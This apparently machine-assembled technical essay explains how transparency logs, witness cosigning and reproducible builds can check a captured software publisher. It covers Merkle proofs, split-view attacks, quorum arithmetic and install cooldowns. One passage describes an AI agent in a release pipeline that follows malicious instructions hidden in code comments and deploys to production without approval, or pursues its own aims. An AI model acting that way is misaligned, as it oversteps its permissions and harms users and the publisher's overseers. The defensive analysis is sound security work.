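# Transparency logs and reproducible builds as checks on a captured release channel

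## Captured release channels and the two checks

Transparency logs and reproducible builds are two ways for outsiders to check the software that a publisher sends to its users. A transparency log is a public list of releases that its operator can add to but cannot alter without leaving proof. A reproducible build turns source code into a finished program in a way that gives anyone who repeats it the same output, bit for bit. Both matter because so much software now updates itself. A publisher can put new code on millions of machines, and almost none of their owners will ever look at it. This works while the publisher is honest. It is harder to protect users when a thief, a government or someone else acting against them has taken control of the publisher's means of signing and sending software.

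### One update, from source to machine

The release channel is the whole path by which a publisher builds, signs and delivers software to users' machines. The web browser Firefox is a convenient example because its maker, Mozilla, publicly documents this path.

Engineers write source code, the human-readable text of a program, and keep it in a shared repository. A build server compiles the code into binaries, which computers run, and packs them into update files. According to Mozilla's *Update Implementation*, these files go to an update server called Balrog. Automated tasks also give Balrog each file's size, platform, language and hash. Mozilla's *Balrog in Release Promotion* adds that several parties must sign off before a release goes live.

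A hash is a short number that a standard formula computes from a file of any length. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash under a sound formula, so the hash serves as a fingerprint for the file. To make a digital signature, the publisher combines the file's hash with a secret number called the signing key. Anyone with the corresponding public key can confirm that the signature matches the file, but cannot use that key to make new signatures.

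The remaining steps happen on the user's machine. Firefox checks Balrog for updates on a timer and downloads any it finds. The updater verifies the signature, as Mozilla's *Software Update:MAR Signing and Verification* explains, and installs the file when Firefox restarts. On Windows, a helper service lets the update install without the usual permission prompt. Signatures work well for updates. Educated Guesswork's *Why it's hard to trust software, but you mostly have to anyway*, an essay by a former Mozilla engineer, points out that someone installing a program for the first time has to know whose signature to expect. An updater avoids this problem because it comes from the publisher, who already knows which key should sign the next version.

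Balrog offers different files to different machines. Mozilla's *Database Model* lists the criteria the server uses to choose, including version, language, operating system, memory, and whether the machine has an incompatible screen reader. The server can also send the newest release to only a set share of the machines that ask, and Mozilla's *Application Update Concepts* describes how it picks between two updates by probability. These features have ordinary uses, such as keeping old computers from getting a version they cannot run. The documented rules do not pick out named people, but because the server already chooses which machines get which file, a hostile operator would need to add little to single someone out.

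### Capture and captors

A publisher is captured when a party acting against its users controls its power to sign and deliver releases. That party is the captor. Captors differ in how much of the release channel they control and in how they gained that control.

Someone who steals a signing key may control very little of the release channel. On 31 March 2026, an automated job that OpenAI uses to sign its macOS applications downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used code library. The job had access to the signing certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, the Atlas browser and the Codex coding tools. OpenAI judged in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that the malware had probably failed to take the certificate, but replaced it anyway. Six weeks later, OpenAI published *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), which described how malware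 on two employees' devices had reached code repositories that held signing certificates for Windows, macOS and iOS products. OpenAI found no misuse in either case. A successful thief could have signed code that passed as OpenAI's, but would still have needed a way to get it onto people's machines, such as a fake installer.

Mozilla's requirement of several sign-offs protects against one rogue employee. Its documentation gives the example of a change that needs three approvals from release engineers and one from a release manager. The requirement protects much less against someone who can give orders to all four approvers.

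A government may be able to capture a release channel. In February 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple write a custom version of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, to help it into a phone that one of the San Bernardino attackers had used. The demand was public, which Freedom to Tinker's *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency* (2016), a post on a Princeton University blog, treats as the exception. A government could instead secretly ask a company for its signing key, as US authorities had done with the email provider Lavabit's encryption keys, or demand that the company sign an update itself. In Britain, under section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a company that receives a "technical capability notice" must comply with it and must not disclose that it exists without the Secretary of State's permission. Liberty (2026), a British civil liberties group, describes these notices as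 secret orders to change a service, and reports that Apple has begun a second legal challenge to them after losing its first in October 2025. The order behind the dispute reportedly concerned access to encrypted data. The secrecy rule makes it hard for an outsider to find out whether any notice has ever required a doctored update.

A hostile party can capture a release channel without theft or coercion by buying the company or taking over a small open-source project whose code larger programs include. Every later release is then formally legitimate. The transparency-log project site transparency.dev lists this kind of open-source takeover as one of its standard threats.

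The remaining captor is an AI system that runs the release pipeline, though so far the case for this threat rests mostly on argument. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes that an AI agent confined to a sandbox can still start automated jobs that run with production credentials and deployment rights, so its real reach far exceeds its own permissions. In the paper's illustration, an agent reads a proposed code change, follows malicious instructions in the comments and deploys to production without approval. In that case the captor is whoever wrote the comments, but an agent using the same permissions to pursue its own aims would itself be the captor. By contrast, *From Assistance to Agency* (2026) describes agents in such pipelines as having "bounded autonomy" inside approval structures that humans govern. How long that remains true depends on how many approvals publishers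 hand over to agents.

Attackers target a release channel because of how many machines it reaches and what people do on them. *CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017), which proposes a decentralised update system, calls the usual centralised arrangement "a lucrative and frequently attacked target". The stakes are higher when several products share a certificate. One OpenAI certificate was used to sign several products, including coding tools that run on other developers' machines, so a malicious update to those tools could spread into software that OpenAI has nothing to do with. The artifact, the file that the publisher releases, can also be a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, in which case whoever captures the channel can change the model itself.

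### Why a valid signature does not help

A signature check takes the file, the signature and the public key, and returns yes or no. Those inputs don't show who ordered the signature, why, or whether anyone else received the same file. A malicious update from a captured publisher therefore passes the check for the same mathematical reason as a legitimate one.

Publishers can keep the signing key offline, or in a tamper-resistant device that signs without revealing it. Both measures make the key harder to steal, but as Freedom to Tinker notes, they do not prevent anyone from coercing the organisation into using it. Requiring several signatures helps more, provided the signers are independent of one another. Firefox's update format allows signatures from up to eight parties, though as of April 2015 Mozilla was not using the feature.

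### Who gets the update, and what it does

A captor can send a malicious update to every machine (a universal update) or only to chosen machines while everyone else gets the normal version (a targeted update). A captor who wants secrecy has good reason to prefer a targeted update, because a universal one also reaches security researchers. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) warned that governments or criminals might coerce or bribe vendors into sending compromised updates to particular users. When an app store delivers the updates, the app's publisher cannot easily single out one customer, but the store's operator still can.

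A stealthy payload, such as one that copies messages or keeps a backdoor (a hidden means of access) open for later, is useful to the captor only while nobody notices it. A destructive payload wipes disks or shuts machines down at once. Its effects are obvious, but the captor has what it wanted before anybody consults a public record.

Spyware for one journalist's phone is both targeted and stealthy, so forced publication undermines the secrecy it depends on. The public already has the file for a universal, stealthy update, so detection depends on whether anyone examines it and can trace it to its source. If the update is destructive, exposing it afterwards may help investigators but does not save any machines. Only a check that stops the installation could do that, and a requirement to publish does not stop an update that the captor is willing to publish.

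### What the two checks establish

A log establishes that a release exists and that everyone can see it. The publisher enters the hash of each artifact, and the client, the program that installs updates on the user's machine, checks for proof of the entry. *System Transparency Logging*, a short conference abstract, applies this idea to a captor who controls the signing keys, the release infrastructure, the log itself and some of the independent parties who vouch for it. If clients refuse any artifact that lacks a log entry, a policy known as enforcement, every file they accept leaves a public trace, so secretly sending a malicious version to a few people is no longer the captor's best option. In Freedom to Tinker's iPhone example, if Apple had to disclose every signed image, observers would notice two different files both labelled 11.2.1, or an "11.2.1fbi" that ordinary customers never received.

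Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust*, which announced a log for the company's own Android apps, calls a signature "a certificate of origin" and a log entry "a certificate of intent". Those descriptions are fair when the danger is a stolen key or a leaked development build. Once the publisher is captured, the entry records the captor's intent, and the log can certify only that the release was disclosed.

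To check a release by rebuilding it, an independent party compiles the published source and compares the result with the released file. A match establishes that the binary came from that source. Without this comparison, a captor can publish clean source and ship a binary made from something else. A rebuild doesn't show whether everyone else saw the same source, but a transparency log can.

A log entry shows that the hash of the artifact *a* is on a public list. A matching rebuild shows that *B*(*s*) = *a*, where *s* is the source and *B* is the build process. Neither check shows whether *s* is harmless.

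That last question falls to people who read code, and there is a lot to read. Educated Guesswork estimates that reading Firefox's tens of millions of lines at one per second would take about a year. A malicious publisher can also use an exploitable mistake instead of code that looks hostile, or decide not to fix an existing mistake, which gives it plausible deniability. Nikitin and colleagues concede that a backdoor in the source could get through their system, but the resulting binary stays public, so someone may find the backdoor later.

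### Who does what

| Role | Job | Who might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Builds, signs and delivers releases, and enters them in the log | A software company or open-source project |
| Log | Keeps the public list and supplies proof that an entry is on it | The publisher or an outside operator |
| Witness | Countersigns the log's state only if it extends what the witness signed before | Other companies, civil liberties groups, large customers |
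| Monitor | Reads the entries and looks for any that should not be there | The publisher, researchers, worried users |
| Rebuilder | Compiles published source and compares the result with the release | Volunteers, distributors, contractors under a confidentiality agreement |
| Client | Checks the signature and any required proofs, then installs or refuses | The updater on the user's machine |

Capture changes two of these roles, the monitor and the client. transparency.dev suggests that a publisher monitor the log for signatures it did not expect. This works against a thief but not against an owner who made the signatures, and a company under a secret order may see the entry but have no right to mention it. Someone outside the publisher therefore has to monitor the log. The client is a problem because the publisher usually wrote it. Educated Guesswork argues that a built-in check still protects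 users from a publisher that starts out honest and turns malicious later, and capture often takes that form. A captor can ship a new client without the check, but a client that enforces the check will accept that update only if it is also in the log.

All of this also assumes that outsiders do the checking and that a reported mismatch has consequences for the publisher. Whether these assumptions hold is an empirical question. Theory can establish what a client may conclude from a proof and how many parties must collude to fake one, but not whether anyone is watching. Experiments can measure how often independent builds match and whether people notice a planted discrepancy, usually under easier conditions than an attack. Deployed systems have years of operating records, including unplanned failures, though most of the problems they caught may involve error or theft rather than a captured publisher.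 Reports of real attacks show how captors behave and what a log or a rebuild would have revealed at the time. These reports mostly cover attacks that somebody discovered, so the most successful stealthy ones are missing. Surveys and usage data show how much software either check covers and how many of the people who could look actually do.

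## Theory: what a public log proves

Downloading a whole log before each update would be impractical for clients, so the log operator supplies a few hashes. The client uses them to check that a release is in the log and that nobody has altered the entries before it. Both checks depend on the Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. Ralph Merkle introduced it in his 1979 doctoral thesis.

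### Eight releases in a tree

Suppose a publisher has logged eight releases. The log operator hashes each entry to get eight hashes, A to H. The operator then hashes these in pairs, combining A and B into AB, C and D into CD, and so on, and repeats this with the results until a single hash, the root, remains.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | ABCDEFGH |
| Fours | ABCD, EFGH |
| Pairs | AB, CD, EF, GH |
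| Single entries | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H |

If the operator later swapped the third release for another, C would change, and so would CD, ABCD and the root. Anyone who had kept the old root would notice.

An inclusion proof lets a client check one entry without seeing the other seven. For the sixth release, whose hash is F, the operator sends E, GH and ABCD. The client computes F from the entry itself, hashes E with F to get EF, hashes EF with GH to get EFGH, and hashes ABCD with EFGH to get a root. If this matches the root the operator signed, the entry is in the log. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, each hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 96 bytes. Anyone trying to pass off a file that is not in the log would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

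A consistency proof shows that a log still contains its earlier entries unchanged. Suppose the client remembers the root ABCD from when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The operator sends one hash, EFGH, and the client hashes ABCD with it. If the result matches the new root, the larger tree contains the first four entries unchanged. Four and eight are convenient sizes, and most consistency proofs are longer. When the log had six entries, its root was the hash of ABCD and EF, so a proof from six to eight consists of ABCD, EF and GH. The client rebuilds the old root from the first two and the new root from all three.

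Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof, so a proof for a log of 2³⁰ entries (about 1.07 billion) needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), an essay by the software engineer Russ Cox, describes a version that is simpler to store but has longer proofs. For a billion entries, the longest inclusion proof grows from about 30 hashes to 60, and the longest consistency proof grows from about 60 to 90, which is still less than 3 kB.

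### Checkpoints and tiles

The client gets the root hash from a checkpoint. *Transparency Log Checkpoints* defines a shared format with three essential lines, which give the log's name, the number of entries and the root hash, followed by the operator's signature. An operator must never sign two checkpoints that no consistency proof can connect. Anyone who holds such a pair has evidence of misconduct, and Cox notes that the operator could explain it only by claiming to have been completely compromised.

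A publisher can send the checkpoint and the inclusion proof along with the update. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* demonstrates this with a directory of encryption keys. The client checks all three offline, much as it would check an ordinary signature.

Older log servers compute each proof on request. Many newer ones publish the tree in fixed blocks, called tiles, and let readers pick out the hashes they need. In one of Cox's examples, an 8 kB tile holds 256 hashes, and a proof in a log of 100 million entries requires three full tiles and a small partial one, about 24 kB. That is far more data than the proof itself, but a finished tile never changes, so ordinary web caches can store and serve it. Transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs* argues that this makes logs cheaper to run and easier to maintain. Caching also makes it a little harder for an operator to give one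 reader a different answer from everyone else, since many readers receive the same stored copy.

### What a client may conclude

A valid inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the list that a particular checkpoint describes, even if the log's operator is dishonest. This holds if nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, the client has the right public key for the log, and the client's software performs the check.

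The proof does not show that the entry is the newest one. Valsorda notes this limit in his key directory, and it matters more for software. A captor could withhold a security fix from a chosen user, or send them an old release with a known vulnerability, and the proof would still be valid. An updater that refuses to install older versions prevents the second attack but not the first.

A proof also does not give anyone the file. According to a poster by Möller, one of the developers of Sigsum, a free log system for signed files, each Sigsum entry is 128 bytes and consists of a file's checksum (its hash), a hash of the signer's public key and a signature. A captor could therefore log the checksum of a malicious update without publishing the update. A monitor would then know that the publisher's key had signed something unexpected, but would have no file to examine. Valsorda's directory has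 a similar weakness because it logs only hashes of the keys. If the operator fails to produce an original key, outsiders cannot tell whether the operator lost it or is withholding a malicious one.

An unexplained entry is still much worse for a captor than no entry. A captor can hide an installed release from monitors in only two ways. If the client does not require an inclusion proof, the captor can bypass the log. Otherwise, the captor needs a split view, in which the log operator shows the client a different version of the log from the one monitors read.

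### Split views and gossip

Suppose a captor controls both a publisher and its log. The captor shows one journalist a version of the log in which a malicious release replaces the normal one as the sixth entry. Both this version and the public one have eight entries, a valid root and a genuine signature. The journalist's client receives a correct inclusion proof and installs the update, while the monitors read the public version and find nothing wrong.

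The operator then has to maintain a separate log for the journalist indefinitely, because the journalist's client stores the last checkpoint it accepted and requires a consistency proof before accepting another. As Cox observes, comparing checkpoints with any other client would expose the lie, and so might a single connection through a proxy.

Gossip protocols aim to make these comparisons routine by having clients and monitors exchange the checkpoints they have seen. Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn (2017) explain in *Contour* why this is a poor defence for software updates. An attacker who controls the victim's network can block the messages, and a malicious update can turn off the gossip program as soon as it runs. One protocol proposed for web certificates kept only a fixed number of items to exchange and eventually dropped old ones, so an attacker would only have to block messages until the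 evidence was dropped. Someone who takes a laptop to another network might get a message out in time, but a desktop computer in a monitored office may never connect to another network.

Contour, Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn's alternative, anchors releases in Bitcoin so that the client has its evidence before it installs anything. It combines the hashes of a batch of releases into one hash and stores it in a Bitcoin transaction. Bitcoin groups transactions into blocks, each of which contains the previous block's hash and takes a great deal of computation to produce. The client downloads only the short block headers and uses inclusion proofs to check that the release is in the batch and the batch is in the chain. To create a split view, an attacker would have to cut the victim off from the real Bitcoin network and pay for the computation to produce a convincing false chain.

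A single 235-byte transaction can cover any number of releases, and Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn estimated that Contour would cost the Debian operating system less than $17 a day. Contour makes split views expensive, though not impossible. It also makes software updates depend on a currency's fees and continued health. The other approach is to have independent parties vouch for each checkpoint.

### Witness cosigning

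*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* describes this approach in a design called CoSi. Clients receive the public keys of the publisher and a group of witnesses. Before issuing a release, the publisher sends the witnesses a statement about it, which they check and sign. The client installs the release only if enough witnesses have signed. Because the signatures arrive with the update, an attacker who controls the victim's connection can block an update but cannot make one pass without the signatures. The client's rule can also depend on more than the number of signatures, such as whether the update installs automatically or at the user's request.

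CoSi's designers wanted thousands of witnesses, so they used Schnorr signatures, which can be merged into a single signature, usually of less than 100 bytes. On a test network with simulated delays of 200 milliseconds, 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds, and other tests used as many as 33,000. Collecting the signatures one by one became prohibitively slow beyond about 256 witnesses. These results show that a very large group is technically feasible, but not that thousands of organisations would volunteer. Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn object that somebody has to assemble the group and make sure that no single party is posing as many witnesses.

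Current systems use far fewer witnesses and collect a separate signature from each. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a shared specification, sets out the exchange:

1. The log operator sends the witness a new checkpoint, the size of the last one that the witness signed, and a consistency proof of at most 63 hashes.
2. The witness checks the operator's signature and confirms that the old size matches its own record.
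3. The witness verifies the consistency proof. If the log has not grown, the two roots must be identical.
4. The witness saves the new checkpoint and returns a signature with the time on it.

The witness must compare and save in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two requests arrive together, the witness might save the longer log first and then overwrite it with the shorter one. It would then have no record of the newest entries and could sign a version of the log without them.

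*Transparency Log Cosignatures* defines a witness's signature as a statement that, at the stated time, this was the largest consistent version of the log that the witness had seen. The witness does not vouch for the entries, and will sign a checkpoint that covers a malicious release as readily as any other. CoSi allowed witnesses to do more, such as checking that only one binary exists for each version number. A witness without these extra duties takes very few resources to run, since it needs to store only one checkpoint for each log, and it can serve logs of any kind. Monitors are then solely responsible for reading the entries.

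### How many witnesses must cheat

Suppose there are *n* witnesses and everyone accepts a checkpoint only if at least *k* of them have signed it. A captor who wants the victim and the monitors to accept conflicting checkpoints needs at least *k* signatures on each, or 2*k* in total. There are only *n* witnesses, so at least 2*k* − *n* of them must have signed both. An honest witness never does this, because no consistency proof connects the two checkpoints.

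With 15 witnesses and a threshold of 10, a captor who wants two conflicting versions of the log accepted needs 20 signatures, so at least five witnesses must sign both versions. Five are enough if the captor controls the log, because it can then show one version to five of the honest witnesses and the other version to the remaining five.

A higher threshold makes split views harder, but it also means that fewer absent witnesses can hold up every update.

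| Witnesses (*n*) | Threshold (*k*) | Must cheat (2*k* − *n*) | Absences that block updates (*n* − *k* + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 15 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 15 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 15 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| 3,001 | 2,001 | 1,001 | 1,001 |

The last row matches an example in the CoSi paper, where 1,000 colluding witnesses out of more than 3,000 still cannot produce a split view. If the threshold is half of *n* or less, no witness has to cheat for a split view to occur, because two separate groups of honest witnesses can each approve a different version.

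Clients and monitors can use different thresholds. The number of witnesses that must cheat is then the sum of the two thresholds minus *n*. In Valsorda's example, clients accept 3 signatures out of 10, so updates can continue when several witnesses are offline. Monitors must then see 8 out of 10 to ensure that at least one witness would have to cheat, since 3 + 8 − 10 = 1. The witness protocol does not yet specify how monitors should obtain the extra signatures.

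A captor with only five cheats out of 15 would also have trouble keeping the attack quiet. The five honest witnesses who signed the victim's version could not then sign the public one, so their signatures would disappear from public checkpoints and they would reject the operator's requests. Witnesses may record these requests under the protocol as possible evidence. To keep all honest witnesses from seeing the victim's checkpoint, the captor would need ten cheats, enough to meet the threshold without any honest signatures.

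Sigsum's design notes (2021) describe an easier attack that needs no cheating witnesses. The operator keeps one honest log but gives monitors an old checkpoint, or new ones very slowly. The victim accepts a malicious release from the latest part of the log, which the monitors have not reached. No two checkpoints conflict, so there is no misconduct to prove afterwards. To limit this, witnesses can timestamp their signatures and monitors can reject checkpoints older than a set age. The operator can then hide an entry from monitors only for that long. This check is easy to forget. Valsorda left it out of the first version of his directory and later added it in about 15 lines of code.

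### When witnesses are not independent

The quorum rule counts witnesses as though each were independent, which can mislead when one organization runs several of them. ArmoredWitness, for example, is a small open-source device that a volunteer custodian plugs in and leaves running. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that trusted custodians hold 15 of these devices. TrustFabric, a Google team, created and operates the network, and the post acknowledges that it is the single "reputational unit" behind all 15.

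If the 15 devices were independent, a threshold of 10 would force a captor to corrupt five of them. But if one organisation can change the software on all of them, a single order or stolen key could corrupt the whole set. The custodians provide some protection, because nobody can seize all the hardware at once and a suspicious custodian can unplug a device. The devices also have reproducible software and their own transparency log, so a doctored version should leave a trace, but that log needs witnesses whom TrustFabric does not control. Against a captor who can give orders to TrustFabric, the devices offer protection much closer to that of one witness than that of 15 independent ones.

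A log operator's own witness should not count either. Valsorda's directory requires signatures from two of three witnesses, run by TrustFabric, Mullvad (a VPN company) and his own company, Geomys, which also operates the log. With *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, one witness has to cheat, and a captured Geomys could be that witness. It could show one version to TrustFabric and another to Mullvad, and sign both. Requiring both outsiders to sign would close this gap, but then a failure at either one would hold up every new entry.

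### Witness networks in 2026

TrustFabric's first witness network, OmniWitness, covered logs for the Go programming language, Sigstore and Android, among others. Its volunteers struggled to keep their software and their lists of logs up to date. The Witness Network (witness-network.org) addresses the problem of outdated lists with an open list of logs that witnesses load automatically. To join, Valsorda submitted a three-line entry for his directory, and a handful of witnesses picked it up.

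Many of the available witnesses were still for testing. Transparency.dev warns that TrustFabric may reset its development witness or change its keys without notice. The internet company IPng Networks also runs a witness for testing.

Staging witnesses are closer to the finished service. TrustFabric intends to keep its staging witness stable but operates it on a best-effort basis. According to IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency*, the company has tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and promises to support it until December 2029. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* says its witness runs the latest development software and has "decent odds of encountering bugs".

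Neither TrustFabric nor IPng Networks had a production witness ready, and IPng Networks had not set a launch date. Sigsum was further ahead. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes a production policy, which lists the logs and witnesses a client should trust and sets the number of signatures it should require. The policy names two logs, run by Glasklar Teknik and Mullvad, and three witnesses, run by those two companies and Tillitis. All three companies have the same parent. Rudberg acknowledges this weakness and expects later policies to add more independent witnesses. Until then, a captor who controls the parent may be able to control every log and witness on the list.

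### If someone can forge the signatures

The quorum rule also assumes that nobody can sign for an honest witness without its key. That assumption came into doubt in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, so any consequences for transparency logs can only be inferred.

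An advisory that the US National Security Agency had issued three days earlier offers some clues. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the one behind the very common signature scheme Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. His main evidence is that the agency's list of algorithms organisations should look for in their systems includes Ed25519 but not RSA, an older scheme. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, was more pessimistic. Prince, who said he had received a briefing, told people to assume that RSA is affected too (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

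Sigsum uses Ed25519, and so does the older of the two witness signature formats. If Valsorda is right, an attacker with enough computing power might be able to work out a witness's secret key from its public key. The quorum rule would then offer little protection, because the same attack could work on every witness, even if they belonged to unconnected organisations in different countries. The attacker could forge all their signatures on a false checkpoint without any of them seeing it.

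The Merkle tree itself would probably be safe, since neither Valsorda nor Prince suggests any problem with hashes. A monitor that had kept an old checkpoint could still tell if someone rewrote the log. But two conflicting checkpoints would no longer prove that the operator had cheated, because the operator could plausibly blame a forger.

The current specifications for checkpoints and witnesses already recommend a replacement signature scheme, ML-DSA-44, which is one of the NIST post-quantum schemes. Each signature is 2,420 bytes instead of 64, so ten of them add about 24 kB to an update, a trivial amount for most software. IPng Networks already publishes both ML-DSA and Ed25519 keys for its testing and staging witnesses.

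In November 2026 Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on the family of mathematical problems behind ML-DSA. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from CIRG, a group that reviews cryptographic incidents, found that the attack needs vastly more computation against the NIST standards than older attacks that are already impractical. The group still advises choosing the highest security level that an application can support, and ML-DSA-44 is the lowest ML-DSA level. It also encourages combining schemes based on different mathematics. A log could do this without a new format, because a checkpoint can carry several signatures and a client could require each witness to sign with two such schemes.

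Publishing new keys does not protect anyone whose client still accepts the old ones. Valsorda argues that authentication in general is secure only once no vulnerable key remains trusted. Sigsum does not change a policy after releasing it, so its users will have to switch to a new one. Software that updates itself will normally receive the new list of witness keys as an update, which the client will check against the old list. Publishers therefore need to deliver the new list before anyone can forge signatures from the old keys.

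## Theory: when exposure deters a captor

If clients accept only logged updates and enough independent witnesses vouch for the log, a captor has to publish the malicious artifact or give up the attack. Clients will install a logged update even if it is malicious, so the log deters only a captor who expects somebody to notice the entry and expects to suffer for it.

### Attackers who fear exposure

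A covert adversary, in cryptography, is an attacker who will break any rule but does not want to be caught. Aumann and Lindell introduced the idea in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007) for groups who compute something together from private data, such as the result of an auction, without trusting one another. Earlier work had mostly assumed either semi-honest parties, who follow the rules but learn what they can from the messages they receive, or malicious ones, who may do anything. Protocols for semi-honest parties were efficient but gave weak protection, and those that protected against malicious parties were usually too slow to use. Aumann and Lindell thought the covert model fit much of business, politics and diplomacy, where people cannot risk the embarrassment of being caught.

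Covert security guarantees that if a party cheats, the others detect it with a probability of at least ε, called the deterrence factor. In the basic protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of the calculation and the other opens one at random to inspect it. A party that doctors one copy has an even chance of exposure, so ε = 1/2. Preparing ten copies and opening all but one raises ε to 9/10. A party that cheats without being detected still gains what it cheated to get.

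Release logs fall short of this model in one respect. Aumann and Lindell required the protocol itself to detect cheating. They rejected a looser definition that only required cheating to leave a detectable difference in the messages, because the honest parties might have no practical way to find that difference. Comparing two checkpoints can expose a split view automatically, but a malicious release stays in the log undetected until a person or a scanner recognises it, so nobody knows ε in advance.

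Logs do better at proving misconduct to others. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) points out that in the original covert model, a party who caught a cheat could not prove it to anyone else. Asharov and Orlandi added such a proof in 2012. A signed log entry provides part of one, since anyone can confirm that the publisher's key signed the file. It does not show who was using the key, or that the file is malicious.

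### The argument from the Apple dispute

Bryan Ford, one of CoSi's designers, applied similar reasoning to software updates in his Freedom to Tinker post on the dispute between Apple and the FBI. If iPhones refused any system image that lacked witnesses' signatures, Apple would have to show the image to outsiders before it could obey a secret order.

The case also showed why the proof has to come before installation. The FBI had the phone, so it could have installed the doctored system and kept the phone offline, which would have prevented any later check from reporting it. Ford argued that the restriction would also benefit Apple, because customers and governments abroad would have less reason to suspect its updates. The CoSi paper, *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, compares the arrangement to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast before he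 could hear the Sirens. It also points out that witnesses make a stolen signing key less valuable to anyone who wants to use it secretly.

But in Ford's reading, the FBI wanted a public fight to set a court precedent, and Apple had reportedly asked for the order to be sealed. A log would not have embarrassed a government that was already publicising its demand. The FBI later got into the phone without Apple's help, as NBC29's *Rutherford Institute Concerned Over FBI Bypassing Apple* reported. Captors who give up on one release channel may likewise find another way in. A report by the security company Intel 471 found that attackers were already probing routes that newly hardened software registries did not cover, according to Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Attackers Are Targeting AI Coding Tools* (2026). Closing the release channel is still worthwhile if the other routes reach fewer machines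 or take more effort to use.

### When an attack pays

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a spy who controls a publisher gains 1 unit for each day that a malicious update goes unnoticed and loses 50 units when somebody exposes it. If the spy expects *D* days before exposure, the expected net gain is *D* − 50, so the threat of exposure deters the spy only if *D* is less than 50.

| Attack (invented numbers) | Gain | Loss on exposure | Profit |
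|---|---|---|---|
| Spying, 180 days unseen | 180 | 50 | 130 |
| Spying, 2 days unseen | 2 | 50 | −48 |
| Destruction, complete within an hour | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The spy breaks even at 50 days. Without a log, *D* depends on when a victim notices something wrong, which could take years if the update went to one journalist's phone. With a log, *D* also depends on how quickly monitors find and investigate the update's entry. If nobody monitors the log, it doesn't change *D*.

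The loss varies just as much between captors. A company's new owner might lose most of its customers, but an anonymous thief may lose only the stolen access. If that access is worth 5 units, the thief gains more than he loses from any attack that goes unnoticed for more than five days. Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn make the related point that detection after the fact works best where somebody can punish the offender.

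For the destructive update, it makes no difference whether exposure comes after two days or 180. In the example, the captor would attack unless the expected penalty exceeded 100 units or something was likely to stop the installation.

### Waiting before installation

Clients could refuse to install a release until it had been in the log for, say, 72 hours. They could check this using witness timestamps. If witnesses signed a checkpoint covering the release at least 72 hours ago, the release has been in the log at least that long. Monitors would have three days to examine each release before any machine ran it.

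How much waiting helps depends on how quickly the checks expose a malicious release. The simplest assumption is that an unexposed release has the same chance of exposure in every hour, so the time to exposure follows an exponential distribution. If exposure takes *m* hours on average, the chance that a malicious release is still unexposed after a wait of *w* hours is e^(−*w*/*m*). For an average of 12 hours and a wait of 72 hours, this is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%.

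| Average time to exposure (invented) | Unexposed after 1 day | After 3 days | After 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 13.5% | 0.25% | Less than 0.0001% |
| 10 days | 90% | 74% | 50% |
| 180 days | 99.4% | 98% | 96% |

If exposure takes 12 hours on average, the clients' 72-hour wait cuts the captor's expected gain from the destructive attack from 100 units to 0.25. The wait does almost nothing against a dormant payload, which stays inactive until a chosen date, if exposure takes 180 days on average. A captor who knows how long clients wait therefore has a good reason to choose a dormant payload.

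Exposure during the wait must also stop the installation. In a package registry, a public collection of code libraries, the operator can delete a malicious version so that clients that waited never receive it. A captured publisher will not withdraw its own update, so someone else would need the power to block it, such as a group of monitors whose signed warnings stop the client from installing it. That group could also block a genuine fix, by mistake or because someone had captured it too, so the client should probably require warnings from several independent members.

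### Evidence from package managers

Waits of this kind, called "cooldowns", have recently come into wide use in package managers, the tools that fetch the libraries a program depends on. Nesbitt (2026) found in *Package Manager Trends* that cooldowns had appeared in more tools than any other feature over the previous sixteen weeks. In August 2026 a three-day wait became the default in Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing library updates.

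Before that change, relatively few projects had chosen to wait. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot and found that 135 had set a cooldown by the end of April 2026, most commonly seven days. When the researchers could identify a project's reason, security was at least part of it in most cases. No project abandoned cooldowns entirely during the ten-month study period.

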